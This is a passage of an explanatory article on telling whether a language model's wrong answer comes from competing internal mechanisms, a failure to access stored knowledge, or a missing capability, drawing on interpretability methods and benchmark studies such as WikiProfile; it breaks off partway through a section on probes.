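# How to tell whether a language model's error comes from competing mechanisms or a missing capability

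## Two diagnoses of a wrong answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and writes by adding one token at a time. Training on very large amounts of text sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes. A wrong answer does not by itself show its cause, because different causes can produce the same output. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". Its parameters may not connect Australia with Canberra at all. Or one part of the model may make that connection and raise the score of "Canberra", while another part, which responds to whichever Australian city texts mention most, raises the score of "Sydney" by more.

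The repair depends on which diagnosis is correct. If the link to Canberra exists and something outweighs it, an engineer can strengthen the parts of the model that favour "Canberra" or weaken those that favour "Sydney". *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with models that miscounted closing brackets in code. If the link does not exist, rebalancing cannot create it, and the model needs further training or outside information, such as a document in the prompt. The leading candidate for a truly missing link is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer with A when asked about B.

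The diagnosis also affects how much you can conclude from a low test score. If the model has the capability but a competing mechanism outweighs it, different wording or a small adjustment may bring it out, so the score is a poor guide to what users will eventually get from the model. The score is a much more reliable guide when the capability is missing.

### How a model arrives at its scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token of the input, the model keeps a running state, a long vector of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads this state and adds something to it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, write the update in one line:

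xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here xˡ is the state after layer l, aˡ is the output of that layer's attention block, and mˡ is the output of its feed-forward block. An attention block consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feed-forward block consists of many neurons, each of which adds one fixed vector to the state, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. Below, "component" means a single head or neuron.

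After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final token by a fixed matrix, which produces one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "Sydney" is 2 higher than the logit for "Canberra", "Sydney" is e² (about 7.4) times as likely.

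Since the final state is a sum, a researcher can multiply one component's output by the same matrix to see how far that component raises or lowers each token's logit. Ortu and colleagues do this for whole blocks. They subtract the logit a block adds to one candidate answer from the logit it adds to the other, and the sign of the difference shows which answer the block supports. These values are approximate because the model rescales the state before the final multiplication and each component also affects the layers above it. Removing a component can therefore change the logits by more or less than the component contributes directly.

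Researchers study these mechanisms with a few tools, all of which work on activations, the vectors a model computes at each layer and token position for a given input.

- A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from activations, for example whether the state already carries "Canberra" by the middle layers. It leaves the model's answer as it was.
- Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average over many inputs.
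- Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. If an activation from a run that ends in the right answer repairs a run that ends in the wrong one, that location held something the answer depends on.
- A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to activations to push the output in a chosen direction.

A restoration is a change to the input, activations or components after which the model gives the right answer. Ablation, patching and steering all disturb the model, and a disturbance can change an answer for reasons unrelated to what the intervention is meant to test. Each intervention therefore needs a matched control, which has the same size and form but lacks the content the intervention is supposed to carry.

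### Competition, absence and access failure

**Pathway competition** is an error in which a mechanism that favours the right answer is active, but a mechanism that favours a wrong answer outweighs it. A mechanism here is a set of components that together carry out some operation, such as recalling a fact or copying a word from the prompt. The mechanism that pushes towards the wrong answer is the rival. Ortu and colleagues study a clean case of two mechanisms at odds, with prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Recall of the stored fact favours "Apple" and copying from the prompt favours "Google". (Which of the two is the wrong answer depends on what one takes the prompt to ask for.)

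**Absent capability** is an error in which the model has no mechanism that produces the right answer to the kind of question asked. A model that has memorised "23 + 34 = 57" gets that one sum right but still has no mechanism for addition.

An **access failure** is an error in which the model has the needed knowledge or mechanism but the question does not activate it, and nobody has shown that a competing mechanism is the cause. Without this category, every error in which the capability is present would count as competition, even when there is no sign of a competing mechanism. Such cases are common. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives two human comparisons that distinguish competition from access failure well. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language interfere, which is competition. A student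 may fail a maths problem in her head but solve it at once with pen and paper, which is an access failure, because nothing interfered with her method and she only lacked the room to carry it out in her head.

Geiping and colleagues built a language model that can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few passes the model preferred to fill the gap with "jars", but after more passes it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". The parameters and the question stayed the same, and only the amount of computation changed. A closer look might find a competing mechanism that weakened with each pass, in which case the error would be classed as competition. The label "access failure" is therefore provisional. It means that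 the capability is present and that any mechanism suppressing it is unknown.

### The difference in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how competing mechanisms differ from a missing capability. Let the gap be the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, and suppose that at most two mechanisms contribute to it. If the mechanisms compete, the sound one contributes +3 and its rival −5, for a gap of −2. If the capability is missing, there is no sound mechanism, so only the rival contributes and the gap is −5. When only these two answers are possible, the right answer's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which is about 12% in the first case and 0.7% in the second.

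| What the researcher does | Competition (+3 and −5) | Absence (0 and −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 (12%) | −5 (0.7%) |
| Halves the rival | +0.5 (62%) | −2.5 (8%) |
| Removes the rival | +3 (95%) | 0 (50%) |

Both models answer wrongly at the start, and both improve when the rival shrinks. In the absence case, the improvement stops at zero, where the model has no preference between the two answers. On a test with two options per question, tiny irrelevant contributions would then tip the gap one way or the other, and the model would get about half the questions right. This rise in accuracy from almost nothing to 50% could be mistaken for a recovered capability, but it is only chance performance. With four options and nothing to favour any of them, accuracy would rise only to 25%. The criterion for competition is therefore that weakening or removing the rival must make the answer correct,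 because a rise to chance shows only that the rival was there.

Partially weakening the rival distinguishes the two cases for the same reason. If the researcher scales the rival by a factor s, the gap in the competition case is 3 − 5s, which is positive when s is below 0.6. In the absence case the gap is −5s, which stays negative until s reaches 0. The researcher can also strengthen the sound mechanism. Multiplying its contribution by more than 5/3 corrects the answer in the competition case but changes nothing in the absence case, where that contribution is 0.

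The criterion can give a false result if the researcher reverses the rival's contribution (s = −1) instead of removing it. The gap in the absence case then becomes +5, and the model picks the right answer almost every time, because with two options a push away from the wrong answer is a push towards the right one. Questions with many possible answers reveal the problem, since a model pushed away from "Sydney" may well answer "Melbourne" if it has no link to "Canberra".

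In access failure, the sound mechanism contributes 0 under the wording that fails, as it would if it did not exist, so removing the rival again leaves the model at chance. The +3 appears only under a different wording or with more computation. A researcher who intervenes on the components only during the failing question therefore cannot tell access failure from absence.

### What the researcher may change

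Either diagnosis depends on which interventions are allowed. A model would count as capable of almost anything if enough training were allowed, because training can build a mechanism that didn't exist before. If the only test is an immediate answer to one fixed wording of the question, every error counts as a missing capability. A claim that a model cannot do something is therefore incomplete without a list of what was tried.

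*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines capability on a task as the probability of success under a stated intervention on the task's prerequisites, the smaller tasks it depends on. A model therefore has three capabilities for the same task. "Natural" capability is its success rate with no help, "intrinsic" capability is its success rate when the prompt supplies correct answers to the prerequisites, and "resilience" is its success rate when the prompt supplies false ones. A model that miscounts the objects in a picture but reasons correctly once it has the count would score low on natural capability and high on intrinsic capability, so whether it "can" solve the problem depends on the measure used.

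Disputes that look empirical sometimes depend on what counts as part of the capability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe one about analogies between strings of letters. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on these analogies. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general competence for analogy. Webb and colleagues did not dispute the drop, but replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models do badly unless they can run code. If counting is part of the capability, the failure is evidence that the models lack that capability. If counting is a separate demand, a fair test should give the models a tool for it, and the failure alone is weak evidence about their competence for analogy.

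To tell competing mechanisms from a missing capability, a sensible default is to allow changes that add no new information about the answer: rewording the prompt, giving the model more computation, and scaling components it already has. Training is harder to interpret because it can either expose an existing mechanism or build a new one, so the amount of training needed is part of the evidence.

### Competence and performance

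The dispute goes back to the distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces the distinction to Noam Chomsky, who used "competence" to mean a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" to mean what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate "swim" and has made a performance error. Someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence in Mandarin.

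Firestone's examples from psychology show how researchers learned to separate the two diagnoses. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect things to fall but control their hands badly. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. His failure was stronger evidence of a missing capability because researchers had already removed the obvious obstacle. The same reasoning can be used to argue that a language model lacks a capability, but there may always be an obstacle nobody thought of.

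Applying the distinction between competence and performance to language models requires a definition that does not presuppose a human kind of knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers readily doubt that a good score shows competence but seldom doubt that a bad score shows a lack of it.

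There is less agreement on where in a model to look for competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) locates it in the probabilities a model assigns to whole strings, rather than in the answers it writes when prompted, and notes debate over whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to AI models. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) measures competence from internal activations and finds more there than prompting reveals. The choice of measure affects the diagnosis because activations can contain information that no mechanism uses to produce an answer. Such a model fits "absent capability" about as well as "access failure".

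### What it means to say that a model can do something

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, try to make precise what it means to say that a model "can" do something. They start from a view they think most practitioners hold implicitly: a model can do X if it reliably succeeds at X under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method. On this view, a model that fails under a bad prompt may still have the capability. But the view also wrongly counts some coincidental successes as capabilities. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything.

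So they add a condition. Roughly, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it would reliably succeed if it were "trying" to do X. "Trying" here means that the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at X, which doesn't imply a mind or intention. They propose a two-part behavioural test for this. The output should change when someone alters the input in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the alteration does not matter. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing "23 + 34" with "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model told to output 57 fails the first part. An evaluator then runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest.

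This fits the competition diagnosis fairly well. Suppose the model from the opening example answers "Sydney" both when asked for Australia's capital and when asked for its largest city. Its answer stays the same even though the question has changed in a way that matters, so "Sydney" was not an attempt to name the capital, and the error does not count against the model's ability to name capitals. The condition also guards against false restorations. A steering vector that pushes the model towards "Canberra" whatever the question works the same way as the instruction to output 57.

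The account handles missing capabilities less well. If no output passes the test for trying, there are no attempts on which the model could fail, and the conditional is empty. Harding and Sharadin recognize this difficulty and advise caution about capabilities that a model "tries" to exercise on only a narrow range of questions. They suggest looking at the model's internal states in those cases. They also concede that behaviour never settles which explanation of an output is best, so answering the question may require interventions inside the model.

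They treat training more strictly than everyday usage does. They identify a model with its parameters and architecture, so a fine-tuned model (one that has had some further training) is a different model, and its success does not count as the original's. But if very little fine-tuning is enough, they count that as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. By the same standard, a model with one component removed is also a different model, so ablation also gives indirect evidence about the intact model.

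### Whether the difference is one of degree

A reasonable objection to sorting errors this way is that capability comes in degrees. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats it as the probability of success within a limited computing budget. A model has practically no chance of answering some questions correctly, sometimes succeeds on others, and solves others reliably. On this view, an "absent" capability is one end of a scale. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing. It keeps the logical form of a problem fixed (putting items in order from pairwise comparisons), varies how the problem looks, and reports a profile of results instead of a single score.

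Whether a model has a mechanism for a task is also a matter of degree. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses BERT, an early language model that relied partly on a shortcut to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The shortcut treats the second sentence as following from the first if it uses only words from the first, so "The judge saw the lawyer" would entail "The lawyer saw the judge". It gives the right answer on many pairs. Whether it counts as a mechanism for this kind of question depends on how broadly that kind is defined, and there is no natural cutoff.

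If the sound mechanism in the worked example contributed +0.2 instead of +3, removing the rival would leave a gap of +0.2 and the right answer at 55%, only slightly better than chance. To beat the rival at full strength, an engineer would have to multiply the sound mechanism by more than 25. The error still meets the definition of competition, because the sound mechanism exists. In practice it is close to a missing capability, because hardly any component is selective enough to be amplified that far without amplifying much else. Rai and colleagues found that most of the components they examined raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one.

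The objection is therefore correct about the middle of the scale, and a diagnosis should state how strong the sound mechanism is and over what range of questions it works. The objection is weaker at the ends. An error where the sound mechanism contributes +3 across a whole family of questions needs a different repair from one where it contributes 0 on all of them, even if many cases fall in between.

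## Evidence from changing the question

In the simplest tests, a researcher changes the question, or the text around it, and checks whether the model then gives the right answer. These tests don't require access to the model's parameters or activations, so they also work on commercial models whose developers keep the parameters private.

If a change to the question adds no information about the answer but makes the model answer correctly and consistently, the model already had the capability. The original error then came from either competing mechanisms or a failure to access the capability, and outputs alone rarely show which. Continued failure is weaker evidence that the capability is missing, because a wording nobody tried might still elicit it.

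### Asking again, and the problem of lucky guesses

A model usually picks each token at random, weighted by its probability, so the same question can get different answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. They also asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Every answer was 2 or 3, although the word has one D. The different dates are what you would expect from a model that has no stored birthday and produces a plausible date each time. The repeated miscounting suggests a stable process that gives the wrong result, which could be a mechanism competing with correct counting or just a bad way of counting.

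Resampling can also reveal a right answer that the model usually doesn't give. In the invented example from the previous section, the right answer had a 12% chance when mechanisms competed and a 0.7% chance when the capability was missing. Five samples would include it at least once 47% of the time in the first case and 3% of the time in the second.

A right answer may be a guess. If a model picks at random among four options, its chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%. A researcher who resampled 100 such questions five times each and counted any success would conclude that the model had the knowledge for about 76 of them, when it had none. Three or more successes in five tries happen only 10% of the time (106 chances in 1,024), so requiring a majority of correct answers removes most of the false recoveries. The same calculation applies to five rewordings tried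 once each. Open-ended questions are safer, since a random date matches a given birthday at least once in five tries only 1.4% of the time.

These figures assume that each try is an independent guess. A model with no relevant knowledge may still have a fixed preference, perhaps for the most familiar name on the list, and give the same answer on all five tries. It would then be right five times out of five on about a quarter of the questions, so no threshold for the number of correct tries would reveal that it was guessing. Testing many questions of the same kind and comparing the overall success rate with chance solves this problem.

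### Restoring the context of a fact

A model may have stored a fact in connection with the text where it appeared, and fail when a question comes without that text. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a benchmark called WikiProfile to measure how often this happens. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. Each fact links two things, such as the Scottish band Love and Money and its bassist, Bobby Paterson, and comes with ten questions:

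- Two questions test whether the model has stored the fact. One gives the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears and asks the model to continue. The other gives the same text but ends with a question, because a model trained to chat may continue a passage in some other plausible way.
- Four questions ask for the fact without the passage. Two are direct (who was the bassist?) and two are reverse (which band did he help to form?). Each direction has one wording close to Wikipedia's and one conversational wording.
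- Four questions are multiple-choice versions of the previous four, with four options each.

The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and filtered them using web search. The researchers dropped a fact if any question about it had more than one defensible answer. They also hand-checked 237 facts on which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43.

Each model answered every question eight times, and another language model graded the answers. The score for a question q is

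g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and refusals don't count either way. A model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5, which means at least five correct answers when all eight are gradable.

Calderon and colleagues define two properties of a fact. A model has *encoded* the fact if it passes at least one of the two questions that restore the Wikipedia text. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four questions that leave the text out. They measure knowledge both with and without "thinking", which is anything the model generates to work out its answer before giving it. They measure encoding only without thinking, because thinking could let a model derive a fact it had not stored. The combinations give five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each for four of the 13 models.

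| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
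| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fewer than 0.5% of cases fell into the remaining combination, in which a model knows a fact without thinking but has not encoded it, and the researchers attributed these cases to noise.

Encoding failure is the profile closest to a missing capability. Recall failure and recall with thinking both mean that the model stored information the plain question didn't elicit, so they correspond to access failure or competition. Because the benchmark doesn't test for competing mechanisms, "access failure" is the safer label.

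### How much the models stored and how much they recalled

The stronger models had stored almost everything. Calderon and colleagues report that models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet these models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts without thinking according to the paper's introduction, or 26–34% according to its results section. The detailed figures support the second range, since recall failure and recall with thinking add up to 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. With thinking, the failures fell to 11–12%. (The paper also gives the number of responses as 4 million in one place and about 4.5 million in another. The design implies 4.47 million.)

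Model size affected encoding more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall failures rose from 13% to about a third, because the larger models had encoded more facts that they could then fail to recall. In Gemini 3 Pro, a fact's rarity affected recall more than encoding. The model encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones.

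Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66% of them. The real effect is smaller, because a model that passes one question about a fact tends to pass the others. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, which accounts for another part of the gap. But even on the direct questions alone, GPT-5 missed about 17% of its encoded facts, although the answers were the same ones it had produced when the passage was present.

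The choice of threshold makes less difference. When Calderon and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors.

Defining "encoded" is harder. A model can memorise a sentence without being able to use the fact otherwise, much as it can memorise one sum without being able to add. It may complete the passage with "Bobby Paterson", but perhaps no mechanism leads from a question about the bassist to that name. This case meets the definition of encoding but is also close to a missing capability. One test would be to paraphrase the whole passage before asking the model to complete it. If it succeeds only with the original wording, it has probably stored a string of words rather than a fact it can use.

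Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge other researchers have found in activations may also consist of facts that a suitable prompt would bring out. If so, their test and the activation studies detect the same thing in different ways.

### Rewording the question

Earlier studies had found that language models were sensitive to wording. In WikiProfile, however, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between the wording close to Wikipedia's and the conversational one in any of 104 comparisons, after correcting for the number of tests. The comparisons covered all 13 models, with and without thinking, on direct and reverse questions in both open and multiple-choice form.

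The comparisons are between distributions, however, so they can miss changes on individual questions. Suppose a model passes 700 of 1,000 facts under both wordings, another 100 only under the formal wording, and a different 100 only under the conversational one. Its pass rate is 80% under each wording, so a test comparing the two rates finds no difference, even though the result changes for one fact in five. Finding no difference therefore shows that neither wording was generally harder, but not whether a particular error would disappear under another wording.

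Some flips would also happen without any rewording. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly on each try, it gets at least five of eight tries right 36% of the time. Two runs of eight tries with the same wording would then disagree 46% of the time on whether the model reached five. Showing that a rewording repaired an error therefore requires running the original wording again just as often, as a matched control. Only a difference larger than the one between identical runs counts as an effect of the wording.

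The two wordings were also fairly similar. One refers to "three former members of Friends Again" and the other to "three guys from Friends Again", and both had passed a filter that removed ambiguous questions. Users write vaguer questions than these and put other text around them.

### Changing the text around the question

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), an older study, shows how surrounding text can affect a model's answers. It labels a wrong answer HK⁻ if the model lacks the knowledge and HK⁺ if the model errs despite having it. The study used three models, from Google, Meta and Mistral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

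The researchers first asked the model each question six times, each time after three worked examples. One answer was greedy (the model always took its highest-scoring token) and five were random samples. They classed a question as strong knowledge if all six answers were right and as HK⁻ if none was, and left out the cases in between, about 5%. They then asked the strong-knowledge questions again with different text in front and labelled any wrong answer HK⁺.

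The researchers tried four kinds of text. The mildest was a request for accurate answers, and the harshest was three questions with wrong answers. The other two were a plea for help in a character's voice and a story, with typing errors, about a weak student who only needed to pass a test. Even the request for accuracy produced errors on 4–12% of the strong-knowledge questions, and the wrong examples produced errors on 11–24%. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B first gave "Polar bear" as the national animal of Greenland, but gave "Arctic fox" after the request for accuracy.

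We can't attribute the flipped answers to the request alone, because the number of worked examples also fell from three to one. In a separate check, Simhi and colleagues found that removing the examples altogether changed about 20% of their knowledge labels. Still, the study shows that individual answers flip when the surrounding prompt changes, even if average scores hardly move. The flips also differed between models. When two models both had strong knowledge of a set of questions, only 10–36% of the errors made by either model were common to both.

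Simhi and colleagues then tried to repair both types of error by adding an instruction to answer factually despite any problems in the text. This fixed 9–51% of the HK⁺ errors, depending on the model and setting, and only 0.8–3.2% of the HK⁻ errors. The difference supports their distinction, but the way they chose the questions guaranteed some of it. The model had answered the HK⁺ questions correctly six times in a row under a neutral prompt, so nearly any change that moved the prompt back towards neutral would help. It had never answered the HK⁻ questions correctly.

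The HK⁻ label is also less reliable than it looks. The five samples used a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the logit difference between any two tokens and so makes the leading answer more likely. In the invented case of competition, the right answer would trail by 4 logits instead of 2, and its probability would drop from 12% to 1.8%. There would then be a 91% chance that all five samples were wrong, and the greedy answer would be wrong as well, so the procedure would usually classify this case as ignorance. Although HK⁺ is good evidence that the knowledge exists, HK⁻ shows only that the model did not produce the answer under one kind of prompt.

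### Multiple choice and short lists of candidates

Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise an answer it fails to produce. However, they also narrow the answer to a few options, so partial knowledge may be enough to choose correctly. WikiProfile's question about the bassist of Love and Money lists Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. A model that has never linked Paterson to the band may still link Grant with singing and Kerr with drums, which leaves two names and a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

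Calderon and colleagues guard against some of this. They shuffle the options so that the right one appears exactly twice in each position over the eight tries, so a model that always picks the first option scores 25% and fails. A model that picks at random passes a question 2.7% of the time, but one that can rule out two options and picks at random between the others passes 36% of the time. Success on multiple choice is therefore strong evidence of stored knowledge only if the model cannot eliminate the wrong options on other grounds. This matters for the reversal curse, where Calderon and colleagues rely on multiple-choice results.

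Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked at the model's own candidate answers without supplying options. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the k tokens with the highest scores, so it requires access to the scores as well as the answers. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, they report a Hits@1 of 17.2% and a Hits@5 of 57.9% for Meta's Llama 3 8B. They concluded that the model had stored far more than its answers suggested. In one of their examples, a model answered that the capital of Washington state was Seattle but also gave a high score to the right answer, Olympia.

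The size of the jump depends on a lenient scoring rule, which counts a token as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. The token "land" would be a hit for Finland, Iceland and Poland. The model's greedy answers were right on only 5–10% of the same kind of questions, which suggests that even Hits@1 includes some wrong answers. The headline Hits@5 of 57.9% is also doubtful, because the paper's own breakdown gives 48.3% for popular entities, 42.4% for less popular ones and 36.9% for rare ones, and no average of these can be that high.

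Even under a stricter rule, a top-five hit might not show that the model knows the answer. A list of five plausible cities in Washington state would probably include Olympia, even if the model had no link between Olympia and the word "capital". You could check this by asking other questions about cities in the state, such as which is the largest. If Olympia ranks just as high for those, its rank reflects an association with Washington. If it ranks much higher when the question asks for the capital, the model has stored something about capitals, and a top-five hit is fair evidence that one mechanism favours the right answer but is outweighed by another.

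Tao and colleagues used a prompt that allowed the model to answer "unsure". They removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens from the candidates for the first token, started the answer with the best remaining one, and let the model continue. On popular DBpedia entities, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B, from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B, and from 16.5% to 16.7% for a Mistral model. The recovered answers are better evidence than the hits because the model produced them in full. They are also much rarer. Llama 3 8B gained about 4 points, although its Hits@5 was nearly 40 points higher than its accuracy. In most of the remaining cases, either a wrong answer ranked above the right one or the three-character rule had counted a wrong token as right.

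### Asking for the component facts separately

If a model fails a question that requires several facts but gives each fact correctly when asked for it alone, missing facts cannot explain the error. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied this test to 2,925 questions about scientists. Each question describes a person in terms that fit two similar scientists and adds one fact that rules out one of them. In the paper's example, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the added fact is that the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". Two further questions, one about each candidate, check whether the model has the deciding fact.

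The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, each with less and with more reasoning before the answer. Error rates on the combined question ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In 36% to 80% of the errors, the model had answered both component questions correctly. It had answered both incorrectly in at most 5.5% of the errors.

Gemini, with less reasoning, answered both component questions correctly for 97% of the items, and 78% of its errors fell among them. If the component knowledge had made no difference, about 97% of the errors would have fallen there. Its error rate was 2.0% when both component answers were right and 19.1% otherwise, so missing facts did raise the risk of error. DeepSeek without reasoning erred on 34.5% of the items when it answered both component questions correctly and on 41.3% when it didn't, so the facts hardly helped. Luck may explain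 part of this, because a model can answer a simple component question correctly by guessing. With two yes-or-no questions, for example, guessing gets both right a quarter of the time.

To test whether the models could compare two people at all, Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles into the prompt. Errors fell to zero in six of the eight configurations and to at most 3.4% in the other two, so the models could compare facts that were in front of them. Their answers to the component questions show that they could often recall the facts as well. The errors arose when the models had to recall the facts while comparing them.

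Hu and colleagues explain the errors as competition. In their mathematical model, a question activates a sound path and a shortcut. Under their assumptions, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one are at least roughly

(training frequency of the shortcut ÷ training frequency of the sound path) × (confidence of the shortcut ÷ confidence of the sound path)

One assumption of the formula is that the wording of the question does not shift the balance between the two candidates. The formula therefore describes what would happen if training frequency decided the matter, and evidence that it does must come from elsewhere. The simplest version of the idea, that models favour the more famous candidate, failed a test. Hu and colleagues measured each scientist's fame by the traffic, length and links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3% of the questions, but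 every configuration made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. They infer that the shortcut must connect particular scientists with particular attributes, but acknowledge that their behavioural evidence does not reveal the mechanism. Since nobody has demonstrated a competing mechanism, these errors count as access failures for now.

The same paper includes 500 questions about everyday choices, in which the prompt contains the deciding information. One question of this type asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because they associate short distances with walking, although the car has to be there. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. No model can have failed for lack of the stated facts, but a model might not connect a car wash with the need to bring a car, so component questions would still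 be useful.

### Letting the model write before it answers

Written reasoning gives a model more computation and lets it use its own intermediate results. It was the most effective restoration in WikiProfile. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known without it. For facts that were not encoded, one passage of the paper gives a recovery rate of 5–15% and another gives 5–20%.

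Thinking could improve a model's answers in three ways. It might make the answers more varied, so that one is right by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, for example by reasoning that the band Oasis came from Manchester and that a certain Manchester club hosted new bands. Or it might help the model reach the stored fact itself. More variety could raise a score from 0 to 2 right answers out of 8, but it couldn't make a model right nearly every time. The models trained to think became more consistent, which is evidence against variety as the explanation for their gains. The Gemma models, which thought only because the prompt told them to, more often gave at least one right answer but were less often right every time, so variety may well explain their gains.

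Choosing between inference and recall is harder. Calderon and colleagues favour recall because each fact requires only one step and because thinking helped mainly with encoded facts. They concede that inference would produce some of the same pattern, since a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. The comparison is also uneven because an encoded fact can fail to be "known" on a single borderline question out of four, whereas a fact that is not encoded will usually fail several. If the model reliably answers three questions and has even odds on each try at the fourth, the fact would count as known on 36% of reruns without thinking. A second run without thinking would show how much of the 40–65% is this noise.

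Letter counting shows a different limit. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, spells the word out, checks each letter and correctly counts one D. Writing the letters out separates them, so R1 can count them in a series of easy steps. Its success shows that it can recall how a token is spelled, recognise a D and keep a tally, but not that it has a direct route from the four tokens to the number.

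When thinking helps a model recall a bassist's name, the name was probably already stored in its parameters. A letter count, however, may not have existed in the model until it wrote out the spelling. So a model could lack any mechanism for counting letters immediately and still count them reliably when it has room to write.

Two further checks would strengthen the letter-counting evidence. The first is to let V3 itself spell the word before answering, which would be a fairer comparison because R1 has different parameters and the V3 prompt asked for the number with no commentary. The second is to have the model write equally long but irrelevant text before it answers. If that also corrects the count, the model needed the extra computation, whereas if only the spelled-out letters help, their content matters. Both effects seem to occur in the recall of facts. Calderon and colleagues cite Gekhman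 and others, who found that thinking helps partly by adding computation and partly because writing down related facts primes the answer.

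## Evidence from probes of internal activations

Rewording and resampling reveal a stored fact only if the model outputs it. A probe may find signs of the fact without that output, in the model's activations. If a probe can identify the right answer from the activations of a model that answers wrongly, the model has probably stored something about that answer. However, a probe is a small trained model, and it can succeed for reasons unrelated to the answer.

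### How researchers train and test a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that answers "Sydney" also carries information that the capital of Australia is Canberra. She would usually proceed like this:

1. She collects many other questions, with right and wrong answers to each, and labels every answer.
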